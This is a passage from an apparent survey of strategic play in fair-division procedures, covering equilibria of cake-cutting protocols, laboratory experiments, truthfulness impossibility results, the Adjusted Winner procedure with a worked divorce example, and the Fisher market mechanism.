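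The proof relies on the fact that, in equilibrium, a rival must call at the same moment as the winner in every round but the last. Otherwise the winner could wait a little longer and get more. Suppose Bob envies Carol. If she leaves before him, he can call just before she does and take almost all of her piece. If she leaves after him, he can stay silent until her round. His rival then takes the piece Bob would have taken, and in each later round someone still calls at the old place, so the cuts don't move. When the knife nears the end of Carol's piece, Bob calls just before she does. He gains in both cases, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

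For the converse, take any envy-free division into connected pieces and give the owners priority in order from left to right. Let everyone plan to call exactly where each piece ends. Then nobody can push a cut further right, and nobody wants to swap pieces.

In the three-person example, selfish play removes the envy that honest play creates. An envy-free division must give Alice the left-hand piece, ending between 5/12 and 7/9, and let Bob and Carol split the rest equally. Alice therefore gets at least about 0.417 in every equilibrium, compared with 0.333 under honest play.

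### How much welfare the equilibria lose

In the running example, suppose Alice has priority in ties and so gets the left-hand piece. Every cut from her midpoint, 0.278, to his, 0.722, is envy-free and an equilibrium. A cut at 0.5 gives both players 0.9, which is the best allocation, so the price of stability for this pair is 1. A cut at either end gives one player 0.5 and the other 0.944, so the egalitarian price of anarchy is 1.8.

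If Bob has priority instead, there is no pure equilibrium. The two players would have to call together, and Bob would get the left-hand piece. He would be content with it only if the cut was at 0.722 or further right, but Alice would be content with the right-hand piece only if the cut was at 0.278 or further left. Brânzei and Miltersen use a similar pair of players to prove that equilibria can fail to exist. The referee would have to know the players' values to choose a suitable order of priority, and in some disputes the order is already fixed. For example, countries dividing land after a war may have agreed on priorities in advance.

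The problem mostly disappears if we accept approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. These exist under any tie-breaking rule, and the envy in them is at most $\varepsilon$. In the running example, Alice can plan to call at 0.5 and Bob at 0.501. This avoids a tie, and Alice could gain at most 0.0002 by waiting longer. *The Price of Indivisibility in Cake Cutting* (2018) modifies the game so that, for a certain class of cakes, exact equilibria exist without a special tie-breaking rule.

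The good equilibria in the running example depend on threats that Bob would regret carrying out. To keep the cut at 0.5, he must plan to call there himself, but if Alice stayed silent he would get the left half, which is worth 0.1 to him. He would do better to stay silent too, because the left-hand piece is worth at least as much to him as the right-hand one only from 0.722 onwards. If Alice reasons this way, she will wait until 0.722, and the players will get the same shares as in one-round cut-and-choose, 0.944 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. Brânzei and Miltersen do not test the threats this way. They restrict players to thresholds because the full game in continuous time seems very hard to analyse.

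With other preferences, even the best equilibrium can be poor. In the earlier example, Alice wants the outer quarters of the cake and Bob wants the middle half. If each also places a tiny value on the rest and pieces must be connected, Alice can't get much more than half of the cake's value to her unless Bob gets almost nothing. The egalitarian price of stability for two players is therefore 2, the most it can be for a proportional procedure.

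With $n$ players, the egalitarian price of anarchy reaches its limit of $n$. Suppose a cake has three equal sections with a cherry in each. Alice cares almost only about cherries, Bob about the sponge in the middle section and Carol about the sponge in the right-hand section. Under a suitable order of priority, there is an equilibrium in which Alice gets the left section, Bob the middle and Carol the right. Alice gets 1/3 of her value for the whole cake, and she envies nobody because every section has one cherry. If she got all three cherries and the others kept their sponge, everyone would have almost full value. The loss is therefore a factor of nearly 3, and the same construction with $n$ sections gives nearly $n$. Since all equilibria are proportional, the specialist-and-generalist instances also show that the utilitarian price grows at least like $\sqrt n$.

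These guarantees hold only if every player gets a piece. Brânzei and Miltersen also consider a single-round game in which one player wins a piece and the rest get nothing. Any loser would rather call a little earlier than the winner, so the only pure equilibria leave everyone with nothing, and the price of anarchy is infinite. Envy-freeness can also fail if thresholds may depend on which players have already left. A player who waits may then change where the others call later, so the argument about rivals no longer works.

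### Protocols made of cuts and choices

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division*, Brânzei and colleagues prove results for a class of procedures they call *generalised cut-and-choose protocols*. At each step, a specified player either cuts the cake within given intervals or picks one of several marked pieces to keep. The next step can depend on the order of the cuts along the cake and on earlier choices, but not on the exact position of a cut. Players never report their values, so their moves alone determine who gets what.

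The class includes cut-and-choose and a version of the Dubins-Spanier procedure in which everyone marks the cake and whoever made the leftmost mark takes the piece up to that mark. It also includes the Even-Paz procedure, in which the players mark their midpoints, the median mark divides the cake into two pieces and the players into two groups, and each group repeats the process on its own piece. The class excludes procedures with a physically moving knife and those with no limit on the number of steps.

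*Equivalence of Models of Cake-Cutting Protocols* (Goldberg and Iaru, 2021) shows that a simpler design, in which the players first make all their cuts and then choose between branches that lead to different allocations, is equally powerful. Equivalence here concerns how much envy each player can rule out, so two equivalent protocols may still have different equilibria.

Some protocols in the class have no exact equilibrium, even with one player. Suppose Alice makes three cuts and may then take one of the two pieces between neighbouring cuts, but only if she made the cuts from left to right, all at different points. She would make the first cut at 0, the third at 1 and the second as close to 1 as possible. If she values the cake evenly, a second cut at 0.999 gets her 0.999 of its value, but she can always get more by cutting closer to 1.

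Brânzei and colleagues prove that every protocol in the class with a bounded number of steps has an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$. They replace the continuous cake with a grid whose cells are worth almost nothing to any player. The game then has finitely many moves, so they can solve it by working backwards from the last move. Before each new cut, they add a grid point between every two neighbouring points so that the players can make their cuts in any order that was possible on the original cake. Moving from the grid back to the cake changes the value of each piece only slightly, and because the number of steps is bounded, the total error stays below $\varepsilon$. They also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if the protocol may settle ties between cuts with a rule that uses the full history of play and is tailored to the players' values.

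In any proportional protocol in this class, a player who plays honestly is guaranteed at least $1/n$ of the cake, by their own valuation, whatever the others do. Selfish players therefore each get at least $1/n-\varepsilon$ in an approximate equilibrium.

The protocol does have to be proportional. The simple chain of cut-and-choose rounds in *A compositional game to fairly divide homogeneous cake* is not proportional, because the shares keep halving. The paper fixes this by requiring whoever holds the bigger piece after each round to cut it for the next arrival. With three people and a uniform cake, the first player now cuts off one third. If she made that piece slightly bigger, the chooser would take it and she would have to share the remainder, which would be less than two thirds. If she made it slightly smaller, the chooser would take the other piece and leave her with less than a third.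 The paper measures welfare by how equal the shares are and reports a "price of anarchy" of 1 for this rule, but it uses the best equilibrium, so this value is what is usually called the price of stability.

### Envy in an envy-free procedure

Envy-freeness is less robust than proportionality. A player may be able to rule out envy by playing honestly, but equilibrium only requires that nobody can increase the value of their own share. If a dishonest move would give a selfish player a more valuable share but leave them envying someone else, they will still make it.

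Brânzei and colleagues demonstrate this with the Selfridge-Conway procedure, which is envy-free for three honest players. Alice cuts the cake into three pieces she values equally. Bob trims his favourite so that it ties with his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside. Carol picks a piece first. Bob picks next and must take the trimmed piece if Carol left it, and Alice gets the last piece. Whichever of Bob and Carol does not have the trimmed piece cuts the trimmings into three equal parts. The holder of the trimmed piece chooses first, then Alice, then the cutter.

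Suppose Alice wants only one of the untrimmed pieces and Bob wants only the other. Carol values Alice's favourite at 1/7, Bob's favourite at 0, the trimmed piece at 1/14 and the trimmings at 11/14.

- If Carol takes the piece worth 1/7, she has to cut the trimmings and choose last. She can expect at most a third of their value, for a total of 17/42, or about 0.405.
- If she takes the trimmed piece, Bob cuts the trimmings. He doesn't care about them, and in this equilibrium he cuts them into one part that Carol considers worthless and two that she values at 11/28 each. She takes one of those two, for a total of 13/28, or about 0.464.

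Carol prefers the second option, but Alice then takes the other valuable part. Carol values Alice's share at 15/28 and envies her. Alice and Bob both get everything they want, so neither has any reason to change strategy. Kyropoulou and colleagues prove that envy can appear in this procedure even when only one player is dishonest.

### The Thieves Protocol

Brânzei and colleagues also designed the Thieves Protocol, whose Nash equilibria are exactly the envy-free divisions into connected pieces if everyone values every part of the cake. Alice proposes a division into connected pieces, one per player. The other players take turns accepting it or stealing part of a piece, and Alice goes last. A thief can take almost all of a piece but never all of it. After a theft, the protocol ends and everyone except the thief gets nothing. If nobody steals, each player receives the proposed piece.

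If the proposal would leave a player envious, that player could gain by stealing almost all of the piece they envied, so the players cannot all accept such a proposal in equilibrium. Theft can't happen in equilibrium either, because a thief could always have taken a slightly larger part. So in any equilibrium, Alice proposes an envy-free division and everyone accepts it.

This guarantee depends on players caring about arbitrarily small gains. With two players, suppose Bob always steals all but a tiny sliver of whichever piece he prefers. He is within $\varepsilon$ of the most he could get, and Alice gets nothing whatever she proposes, so this is an approximate equilibrium with an infinite egalitarian price of anarchy. The proportional protocols, by contrast, still guarantee each player $1/n-\varepsilon$. No protocol in the class is known to always have subgame-perfect equilibria that are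 all envy-free, and Brânzei and colleagues leave open whether one exists.

### How people play in the laboratory

The 2022 published version of the laboratory study by Kyropoulou and colleagues reports two experiments. In the first, 133 subjects at the University of Essex divided cakes with computer players that always played honestly. In the second, 114 subjects in Mannheim and Heidelberg divided cakes with each other. Both experiments used the seven-round format described earlier. Each cake was worth 120 points to every player, and subjects could earn up to 29 pounds or euros.

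The table shows how often each procedure produced envy over all seven rounds. In symmetric cut-and-choose, each player marks their own midpoint and the referee cuts halfway between the marks. In the last-diminisher procedure, one player marks off a piece, the others may trim it in turn, and the last to trim it must take it.

| Procedure | Players | Envy-free if honest | With honest computers | With other people |
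| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | Yes | 7% | 4% |
| Symmetric cut-and-choose | 2 | Yes | 18% | 24% |
| Moving knife | 2 | Yes | | 12% |
| Selfridge-Conway | 3 | Yes | 29% | 16% |
| Last diminisher | 3 | No | 49% | 19% |
| Moving knife | 3 | No | 64% | 24% |
| Last diminisher | 4 | No | 55% | |
| Moving knife | 4 | No | 77% | |
| Even-Paz | 4 | No | 93% | |

Subjects manipulated every procedure at least 40% of the time, and some up to 85% of the time. Selfridge-Conway was the only one in which honest moves consistently outnumbered dishonest ones. It also produced less envy than the other two three-person procedures, by 28 percentage points in the first experiment but only 5 in the second, where the statistical significance of the difference depended on the method of analysis. Some of the envy in the last five rows would have occurred under honest play too, so the table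 overstates the effect of strategy on those procedures.

Many manipulations backfired. In the first experiment, 56% of manipulations in four-person procedures left the subject with less than the quarter of the cake that honest play would have guaranteed. In the four-person moving-knife procedure, dishonest subjects averaged 19 points, compared with 30 for honest ones. But dishonesty helped in Selfridge-Conway with computer players, where dishonest play averaged 49 points and honest play 40. The theorem that selfish play preserves proportionality applies only to players who have found an equilibrium, and many of these subjects had not.

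When three people played the moving-knife procedure with each other, envy fell from 25% before they knew each other's values to 21% afterwards. Brânzei and Miltersen's theorem predicts no envy in equilibrium, but this is an imperfect test of it because the subjects' cakes had stretches with no value and they played only two rounds with full information.

Kyropoulou and colleagues left out envy-free procedures for four people because the known ones required more than 100 questions. Simpler protocols have appeared since. *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) gives one for any number of players $n$ with a short, elementary proof, although the number of questions can still grow as fast as $2^{O(n\log n)}$. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026) reduces the number to a polynomial in $n$. Both protocols guarantee envy-freeness when the players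 answer honestly.

### Why truthful procedures are not a way out

A procedure is *truthful* if honesty is a best response whatever the others do. A truthful and fair procedure would make manipulation pointless, but the main results for cake cutting are negative.

The worst results are for procedures that ask players step by step where they would cut and how much a piece is worth. Goldberg and Iaru cite a theorem by Brânzei and Miltersen that any truthful procedure of this kind for two players always gives the whole cake to the same player. With more than two players, at least one gets nothing.

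Players have fewer opportunities to manipulate if they report all their values at once. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) notes that truthful, envy-free procedures of this type exist when each player wants certain parts of the cake equally and the rest not at all. Whether they exist for more general preferences was an open question until *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021) proved that no deterministic procedure can be both truthful and proportional. This holds even for two players who value every part of the cake, and even if the procedure may discard some cake. A truthful deterministic procedure cannot even guarantee each player 97.4% of a proportional share, and it is not known whether one could guarantee a smaller fraction.

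In their proof, they assume that such a procedure exists and work out what it must do in six cases. The table numbers four equal parts of the cake according to who gets them. "Wants" means that the player places only a tiny value on the other parts.

| Case | Alice | Bob | Alice gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Values all parts equally | Values all parts equally | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
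| 2 | Values all parts equally | Wants 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Values 3, 4 twice as much as 1, 2 | Wants 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | Wants 1, with 3 next best | Wants 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 5 | Values all parts equally | Wants 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Wants 1, with 3 next best | Wants 1, 3, 4 | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Each allocation follows from proportionality and the requirement that no one can gain by lying. In case 2, for example, Bob could get parts 3 and 4 by claiming to value everything equally, as in case 1. He must therefore get at least as much value by being honest, and he can't have more than half the cake because Alice needs the other half.

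In case 6, Alice could claim to value everything equally and get all of part 1, as in case 5. To make honesty a best response, the procedure must give her nearly all of part 1 when she is honest. Bob can't get much more than half of parts 3 and 4 combined, or Bob in case 4 would gain by claiming to want part 1 as well. His proportional share is half of parts 1, 3 and 4 combined, so he also needs about half of part 1, but nearly all of it must go to Alice.

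The proof relies on players being able to misreport where their preferences change along the cake. With separate divisible goods, whose boundaries are fixed, giving everyone an equal share of each good is truthful and envy-free.

Restricting the players' tastes can help. Bu and colleagues give a truthful, envy-free procedure for cakes where everyone's values rise from left to right, or everyone's fall. Their example is advertising space on a web page, where everyone prefers the top. The procedure doesn't cover the running example, because Alice's values fall from left to right while Bob's rise. Requiring connected pieces makes the problem harder. *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (2017) proves that, under this requirement, no deterministic truthful procedure can guarantee every player any fixed positive fraction of a proportional share.

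Randomisation avoids the impossibility, but it can greatly reduce welfare. One method takes everyone's reported values, divides the cake into $n$ shares that every player values at exactly $1/n$, and assigns the shares at random. Lying can't change a player's expected value, and honest players never envy anyone. In the running example, Alice and Bob each get 0.5, for a total of 1. Both do at least as well under selfish play in cut-and-choose, which gives them a total of 1.444.

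*Incentive Compatible Two Player Cake Cutting* (2012) proves that every truthful procedure, even a randomised one, achieves at most about 93% of the best utilitarian welfare for some pairs of players. That loss, a factor of $8-4\sqrt3$ (about 1.07), is also the price of proportionality for two players.

Some researchers settle for procedures in which lying is risky. Bu and colleagues call a procedure *proportionally risk-averse truthful* if any lie that could help a player could also leave them with less than $1/n$. Cut-and-choose has this property, since a cutter who lies without knowing the chooser's values can end up with less than half. Bu and colleagues also construct an envy-free procedure with this property for any number of players. The moving knife doesn't have it, because if the first of three players leaves with a piece that Alice values at less than 1/3, she values the rest at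 more than 2/3 and can delay her next call a little without risking her proportional share. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* uses a different standard, that lying must improve neither a player's best case nor their worst case, and identifies a proportional procedure that meets it without wasting any cake.

*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures how many other players' reports a player must know to lie without risking a loss. With three or more players, knowing one other report is enough if the procedure scales everyone's values to the same total and then maximises their sum. Under one envy-free procedure, a player must know the reports of all $n-1$ others.

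## Adjusted Winner: two people dividing several goods

A divorcing couple usually has separate goods to divide, such as a house and a pension, and each spouse can report how much each good matters to them. In 1996, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published Adjusted Winner, a procedure that divides the goods based on these reports. It splits at most one good, but it treats all of them as divisible because nobody knows in advance which one it will split.

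*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) lists proposals to use the procedure for divorce settlements, border conflicts, disputes over water and real estate, and arguments about the format of debates. The paper also cites a finding that the agreement between Israel and Egypt during Jimmy Carter's presidency was very close to what the procedure would have produced. New York University patented the procedure and licensed it to the firm Fair Outcomes.

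### The two phases

Each player divides 100 points among the goods. Each good first goes to the player who put more points on it. A player's total is the number of points they put on the goods they received. The player with the higher total then hands over goods, or part of a good, until the totals are equal, starting with the good for which the ratio of the two players' points is closest to 1.

The website NYU's *Adjusted Winner* works through a divorce with these reports:

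| | Husband | Wife |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retirement account | 40 | 50 |
| Home | 30 | 20 |
| Summer cottage | 10 | 15 |
| Investments | 10 | 10 |
| Other | 10 | 5 |

The wife wins the retirement account and the cottage, for 65 points. The husband wins the home and the "other" items, and he gets the tied investments because he is behind, for a total of 50. The wife must now give something up. The retirement account moves first because she loses fewer points on it for each point he gains: 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the cottage. When he has a sixth of the account, each of them has 56.67 points.

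### Why honest reports produce a fair division

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the fractions of their points that Alice and Bob put on good $i$. Aziz and colleagues describe the procedure as lining up the goods so that

$$\frac{a_1}{b_1}\ge\frac{a_2}{b_2}\ge\cdots\ge\frac{a_m}{b_m}$$

and drawing a boundary somewhere along the line. Alice gets everything to the left of it and Bob gets everything to the right. As the boundary moves from left to right, Alice's total rises from 0 to 1 and Bob's falls from 1 to 0. The totals are equal at exactly one point, and the boundary cuts through at most one good.

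If the reports are honest, the division is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing. In any trade, Alice would give up goods from the left of the boundary for goods from the right. The ratio of her value to Bob's is at least as high for the goods on the left as for those on the right, so a trade that leaves Bob no worse off can't leave Alice better off.

Envy-freeness follows from equitability and Pareto optimality. If the equal totals were below 1/2, each player would value the other's share at more than 1/2, and both could gain by swapping. Pareto optimality rules this out, so each player has at least 1/2 and does not envy the other.

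Aziz and colleagues prove that no procedure other than Adjusted Winner guarantees equal values and Pareto optimality while splitting at most one good. They also show that its division maximises the smaller of the two players' values. The truthful benchmark is therefore optimal by the egalitarian measure, unlike in cut-and-choose.

### Gaining by imitation

A player who knows the other's report can exploit the second phase. He reports almost the same values as his opponent, but puts slightly more points than she does on the goods he wants. He still wins those goods, and because he reported low values for them, he appears to need compensation.

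In the divorce example, suppose the wife is honest and the husband reports 49 for the retirement account, 21 for the home, 14 for the cottage, 10 for the investments and 6 for the rest. He wins the same goods as before, but they now count for only 37 points, while hers count for 65. The procedure therefore gives him about 28% of the retirement account instead of 17%. By his true values, his total rises from 56.7 points to 61.3, while his wife's drops to 50.9.

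The effect is larger when tastes are more opposed. Suppose the two halves of the cake in the running example are separate goods. When both players are honest, Alice gets the left half, Bob gets the right half, and each gets a value of 0.9. If Bob instead reports 0.89 for the left half and 0.11 for the right, he still wins the right half, because Alice reported only 0.1 for it, but the procedure also gives him 44% of the left half. Alice then gets 0.503 and Bob gets 0.944. As his report gets closer to hers, her value falls towards 0.5.

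An honest player gets at least half of the total value, by their own valuation, because the procedure gives each player at least half of the points they reported. A player who misreports has no such protection. If Alice and Bob imitate each other, Alice gets the right half and Bob the left, and each has 0.1. Pacuit, Parikh and Salame's *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* concludes that honesty is the only safe policy, though it may not always be the best one.

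### Ties and the existence of equilibria

In an exact equilibrium, the two reports must be identical. If they differ, a player can shift the boundary in their favour by moving their report closer to the other's without changing the order of the goods. But when the reports are identical, every good is tied, and the tie-breaking rule alone determines the order.

The usual tie-breaking rule is a fixed order, such as the order in which the goods are listed. In the running example, putting the left half first suits both players, because Alice's share then starts with the half she likes. If the right half comes first, her share starts with the other half, and at least one player would rather change their report slightly to break the tie. The smaller the change, the better for that player, but with no change at all the tie returns and the fixed order applies again. That player therefore has no best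 response, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Aziz and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium may not exist. Their example has two goods and two players who both prefer the first good, Bob more strongly than Alice. A pure equilibrium may also not exist when players are restricted to whole points. With four goods and seven points per player, a computer search found none when the true values are 1, 1, 2, 3 for one player and 2, 3, 1, 1 for the other.

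Approximate equilibria always exist if players can report any fractions. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is one in which Alice reports her true values and Bob reports a slightly altered copy of them.

- Alice has little to gain by lying. Whatever she reports, Bob gets at least half of the total by the values he reported, and those are almost the same as hers. She therefore cannot get much more than half, which honesty already guarantees her.
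- Bob's small alterations can put the goods in any order he likes. He chooses the order that gives him the most valuable share, by his own values, out of those that leave Alice with about half by hers. Moving his report further from hers would only shift the boundary against him.

If players must report whole points, an approximate equilibrium still exists as long as they have enough points to make such fine adjustments.

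*Informed* tie-breaking makes the alterations unnecessary by letting one player, say Bob, put tied goods in the order that is best for him by his true values. He can then copy Alice's report exactly, and it is an exact equilibrium for both to report her true values. A mediator cannot apply this rule from the reports alone, because the best order depends on Bob's true values, which his report may not match. Bob would have to choose the order himself, and he has no reason to choose one that is worse for him.

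### The 4/3 bound

Each player can guarantee at least half the total value by reporting honestly, so every pure equilibrium is envy-free by the players' true values. With informed tie-breaking, Aziz and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium is also Pareto optimal by those values.

To see why, think of the common report as a list of prices. Each player ends up with goods costing half the total. Bob arranges the goods so that he gets the best bundle he can at that cost. Alice could impose a different order by changing her report very slightly, so in equilibrium she must already have her best bundle too. If $x_i$ is the price of good $i$, then for any good $i$ that Alice holds and any good $j$ that Bob holds,

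$$\frac{a_i}{x_i}\ge\frac{a_j}{x_j}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{b_j}{x_j}\ge\frac{b_i}{x_i}.$$

Multiplying the two inequalities gives $a_i/b_i\ge a_j/b_j$, where $a$ and $b$ are now the true values. The goods are therefore in the same order as under honest play and only the boundary can differ, so the allocation is Pareto optimal.

Selfish play reduces utilitarian welfare by a factor of at most 4/3. Suppose honest play gives each player $V$. At least one player must get $V$ or more in equilibrium, since otherwise both would be better off with the honest outcome. The other gets at least 1/2, which is at least $V/2$ because $V$ cannot exceed 1. The equilibrium sum is therefore at least $\frac32V$, compared with $2V$ under honest play.

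The running example shows that the bound cannot be improved. As before, let each player value their favourite half at $p$. If both report Alice's true values and Bob arranges the ties, Alice gets 0.5 and Bob gets the same share as the cutter in cut-and-choose, $\frac32-\frac1{2p}$, so the utilitarian ratio is

$$\frac{2p}{2-\frac{1}{2p}}=\frac{4p^2}{4p-1}.$$

At $p=0.9$ this ratio is about 1.25, and it approaches 4/3 as $p$ approaches 1. In that limit, honest play gives both players everything they want. In equilibrium, Bob still gets everything he wants, but he also takes half of what Alice wants, even though he barely values it.

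Selfish play can also increase the sum. In another example from the paper, Alice values two goods equally and Bob values them at 0.6 and 0.4. Honest play gives Bob 91% of the first good and Alice the rest, for a sum of 1.091. If Bob copies Alice's report and arranges the ties so that he gets all of the first good, he has 0.6 and she has 0.5, for a sum of 1.1, the highest possible.

### Comparing equilibrium with the best possible sum

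The 4/3 figure compares equilibrium with the truthful benchmark, which can fall short of the best possible sum because Adjusted Winner requires both people to get equal value. Caragiannis and colleagues also study how much this requirement lowers the sum. For example, suppose Alice cares almost only about a piano, while Bob values the piano and a car equally. The sum is highest when Alice gets the piano and Bob gets the car, but Bob then gets only half of his total value while Alice gets nearly all of hers. To equalize them, Adjusted Winner gives part of the piano to Bob, who values it less than Alice does, so the sum falls.

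| | Alice | Bob | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best sum | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Honest play | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Both report Alice's values, Bob arranges ties | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The sum when both people are honest is 1.07 times the equilibrium sum, and the best possible sum is 1.2 times the equilibrium sum.

Aziz and colleagues guarantee only half of the best possible sum of values. The 4/3 proof relies on honest play giving both players the same value, and an allocation chosen to maximize the sum may not do that. They instead use the general bound for proportional procedures, which is 2 for two players and does not use Pareto optimality.

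In the conference version of the paper, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues made the stronger claim that the 4/3 bound holds against the maximum sum. Their proof assumed that each player gets at least 1/2 when the sum is highest, which is not always true. If Bob valued the piano at 0.9 and the car at 0.1, maximizing the sum would leave him with only the car.

The stronger claim is nevertheless true for equilibria that are both envy-free and Pareto optimal. Let $S$ be the equilibrium sum. If $S$ is at least 3/2, the ratio is at most $2/\frac32=4/3$, because no sum exceeds 2. If $S$ is smaller, suppose that reaching the best sum requires moving some goods from Bob to Alice. Three facts limit the gain:

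- Alice already has at least half of her total value, so the goods that move are worth no more to her than the goods she has.
- By Pareto optimality, the goods she has are the ones she values most relative to Bob. Moving the others therefore adds no more to the sum than her present bundle does by being with her instead of him.
- If she has $\alpha$ and Bob has $\beta$, he values her bundle at $1-\beta$, so the difference is $\alpha-(1-\beta)=S-1$.

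The best sum is therefore at most $2S-1$, so the ratio is at most $2-1/S$, which is below 4/3 when $S$ is below 3/2. The same argument works with the names swapped. The guarantee of one half is correct, but a stronger guarantee holds for these equilibria. The utilitarian price of anarchy is 4/3 on either benchmark.

### Equal on paper

Many procedures for two people are proportional and envy-free, but Adjusted Winner is distinctive in also giving the players shares that they value equally. Selfish play can undermine this equality without any sign in the reports, because the players' reported totals are always equal, whether or not the reports are true. Pacuit and colleagues prove that each player gets 50 points when the two reports are identical and more than 50 when they differ. In an exact equilibrium, a mediator would therefore see identical reports and an even split, as if the two people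 had the same tastes.

In the running example, that even split can have a true value of 0.5 to Alice and 0.944 to Bob, who gets as much as an informed cutter would in cut-and-choose. The egalitarian ratio is again 1.8, but the utilitarian ratio is only 1.25.

Some equilibria are more equal. With Bob arranging the ties, the players in this example are in equilibrium whenever they both report the same value for the left half, provided it is more than 0.1 and at most 0.9. If both report that the two halves are worth the same, Alice gets the left half, Bob gets the right, and each has 0.9. This is the same outcome as under honest reporting, although both reports are false. All these equilibria require the players to know each other's tastes, and Aziz and colleagues leave open what happens when players have only partial information.

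## The Fisher market mechanism: reporting preferences to a market calculator

Adjusted Winner works only for two people. A larger group can divide its goods through an imaginary market, in a model that goes back to Irving Fisher's 1891 doctoral thesis. Every player gets the same budget in a currency that is worthless outside the market. The players report how much they value each good, and a central calculator finds prices at which everyone can buy their favourite affordable bundle without any good running short.

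### Prices that clear the market

Each of the $n$ players has a budget of 1, and $p_j$ is the price of the whole of good $j$. Prices and an allocation form a *market equilibrium* if each player has the most valuable bundle that a budget of 1 can buy, and the players together buy all of every good with a positive price. The money has no other use, so the players spend all of it and the prices add up to $n$.

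Suppose the two halves of the cake in the running example are separate goods. If each half costs 1, Alice buys the left half, Bob buys the right, and nothing is left over. If the left half cost 1.8 and the right half 0.2, Bob would want to spend his whole budget on right halves, enough to buy five. There is only one, so the calculator must raise its price.

Because the budgets are equal, each player could have bought anyone else's bundle, so nobody envies anyone else, at least by the reported values. Economists call this outcome a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*.

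### Why the market maximises Nash welfare

For linear valuations, the calculator can find the equilibrium by solving an optimisation problem that Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959:

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^n \log v_i(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\le 1 \text{ for every good } j.$$

The sum of the logarithms is $n$ times the logarithm of Nash welfare, so the solution has the highest Nash welfare possible. To see that it is also a market equilibrium, consider giving player $i$ a little more of good $j$. The objective rises at the rate $v_{ij}/v_i(x_i)$. At the optimum, everyone who holds some of good $j$ must have the same rate, and nobody else can have a higher one, since otherwise moving some of the good would improve the total. Call this common rate $p_j$ and treat it as the price. Each player then gets the same value per unit of money from every good they hold, and no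 other good offers more. Player $i$ spends

$$\sum_j p_j x_{ij}=\sum_j \frac{v_{ij}x_{ij}}{v_i(x_i)}=1,$$

which is exactly the budget. If the budgets differ, the same argument works with each logarithm weighted by the player's budget.

Brânzei and colleagues defend Nash welfare as a fair compromise by considering a player who complains about the allocation that maximizes it. Any allocation that doubled this player's value would cut the product of the other players' values by at least half.

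### A profitable lie

In the *Fisher market mechanism*, the calculator treats the reports as true, so the outcome maximises Nash welfare only if they are. In *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, Brânzei and colleagues give a two-good example with the same preferences as the piano and car example in the last section. Alice wants only the piano, and Bob values the piano and the car at 0.5 each. If both are honest, each good costs 1, Alice gets the piano and Bob gets the car.

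Bob can do better by pretending to care little about the car. Alice doesn't want it, so he still gets it, but its price falls and he has money left to spend on the piano. The table shows what happens if he reports 0.5 for the piano and understates his value for the car.

| Bob's report for the car | Price of piano | Price of car | Alice's value | Bob's value | Nash welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
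| 0.5 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.648 |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.616 |
| 0 | 2 | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.354 |

Bob's value approaches 0.75 as his report for the car approaches zero. If he reports exactly zero, nobody has claimed the car, so the mechanism withdraws it. He therefore has no best response while Alice is honest. The game still has a pure equilibrium, in which both players report 0.5 for each good and the calculator breaks the tie by giving Alice the piano and Bob the car. Bob can no longer make the car cheap, because Alice would buy it if its price fell. Some results assume that at least two players want each good, which avoids this complication.

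With linear valuations, a player can at most double their value by lying, whatever the others report. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* extends this limit to groups. If $c$ players coordinate their lies and none of them loses by it, one of them may multiply their value by up to $c+1$, but they can't all more than double their values.

### When everyone gives the same report

Adsul, Babu and colleagues (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market*, were the first to analyse the mechanism as a game. They show that, for linear valuations, some equilibrium always produces the same allocation as honest reporting. In this equilibrium, every player reports the prices that honest reports would have produced as their values. According to these reports, all players have identical tastes and are indifferent between all bundles that cost 1, so the calculator must break the tie. Adsul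 and colleagues assume that it picks the allocation with the highest Nash welfare by the players' true values, which is the honest allocation.

Nobody gains by deviating. Suppose Alice changes her report and the prices move. The others' reports still agree with the old prices, so they now buy only goods that have become cheaper. At the old prices, their new bundles would have cost more than their combined budgets of $n-1$. What is left for Alice would therefore have cost less than 1, so she could already have afforded it.

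The price of stability for Nash welfare is therefore 1. However, the tie-breaking rule requires the calculator to know the true values, as informed tie-breaking did in Adjusted Winner. For that reason, Brânzei, Chen and colleagues call the assumption "somewhat artificial" in *The Fisher Market Game* (2014).

With two players, Adsul and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium both players report the same values and the outcome is Pareto optimal. Each player does best in the equilibrium where both report the *other* player's true values. In the running example, if both report Alice's values, the left half costs 1.8 and the right half 0.2. The outcome is then the same as in Adjusted Winner, with 0.5 for Alice and 0.944 for Bob.

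Pareto optimality limits the loss for two players to a factor of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. If one player is worse off than under honest play, the other is not. The player who is worse off gets at least 1/2 and could have had at most 1, so the product of the two values falls by at most half. The running example approaches this limit as the players' tastes become completely opposed.

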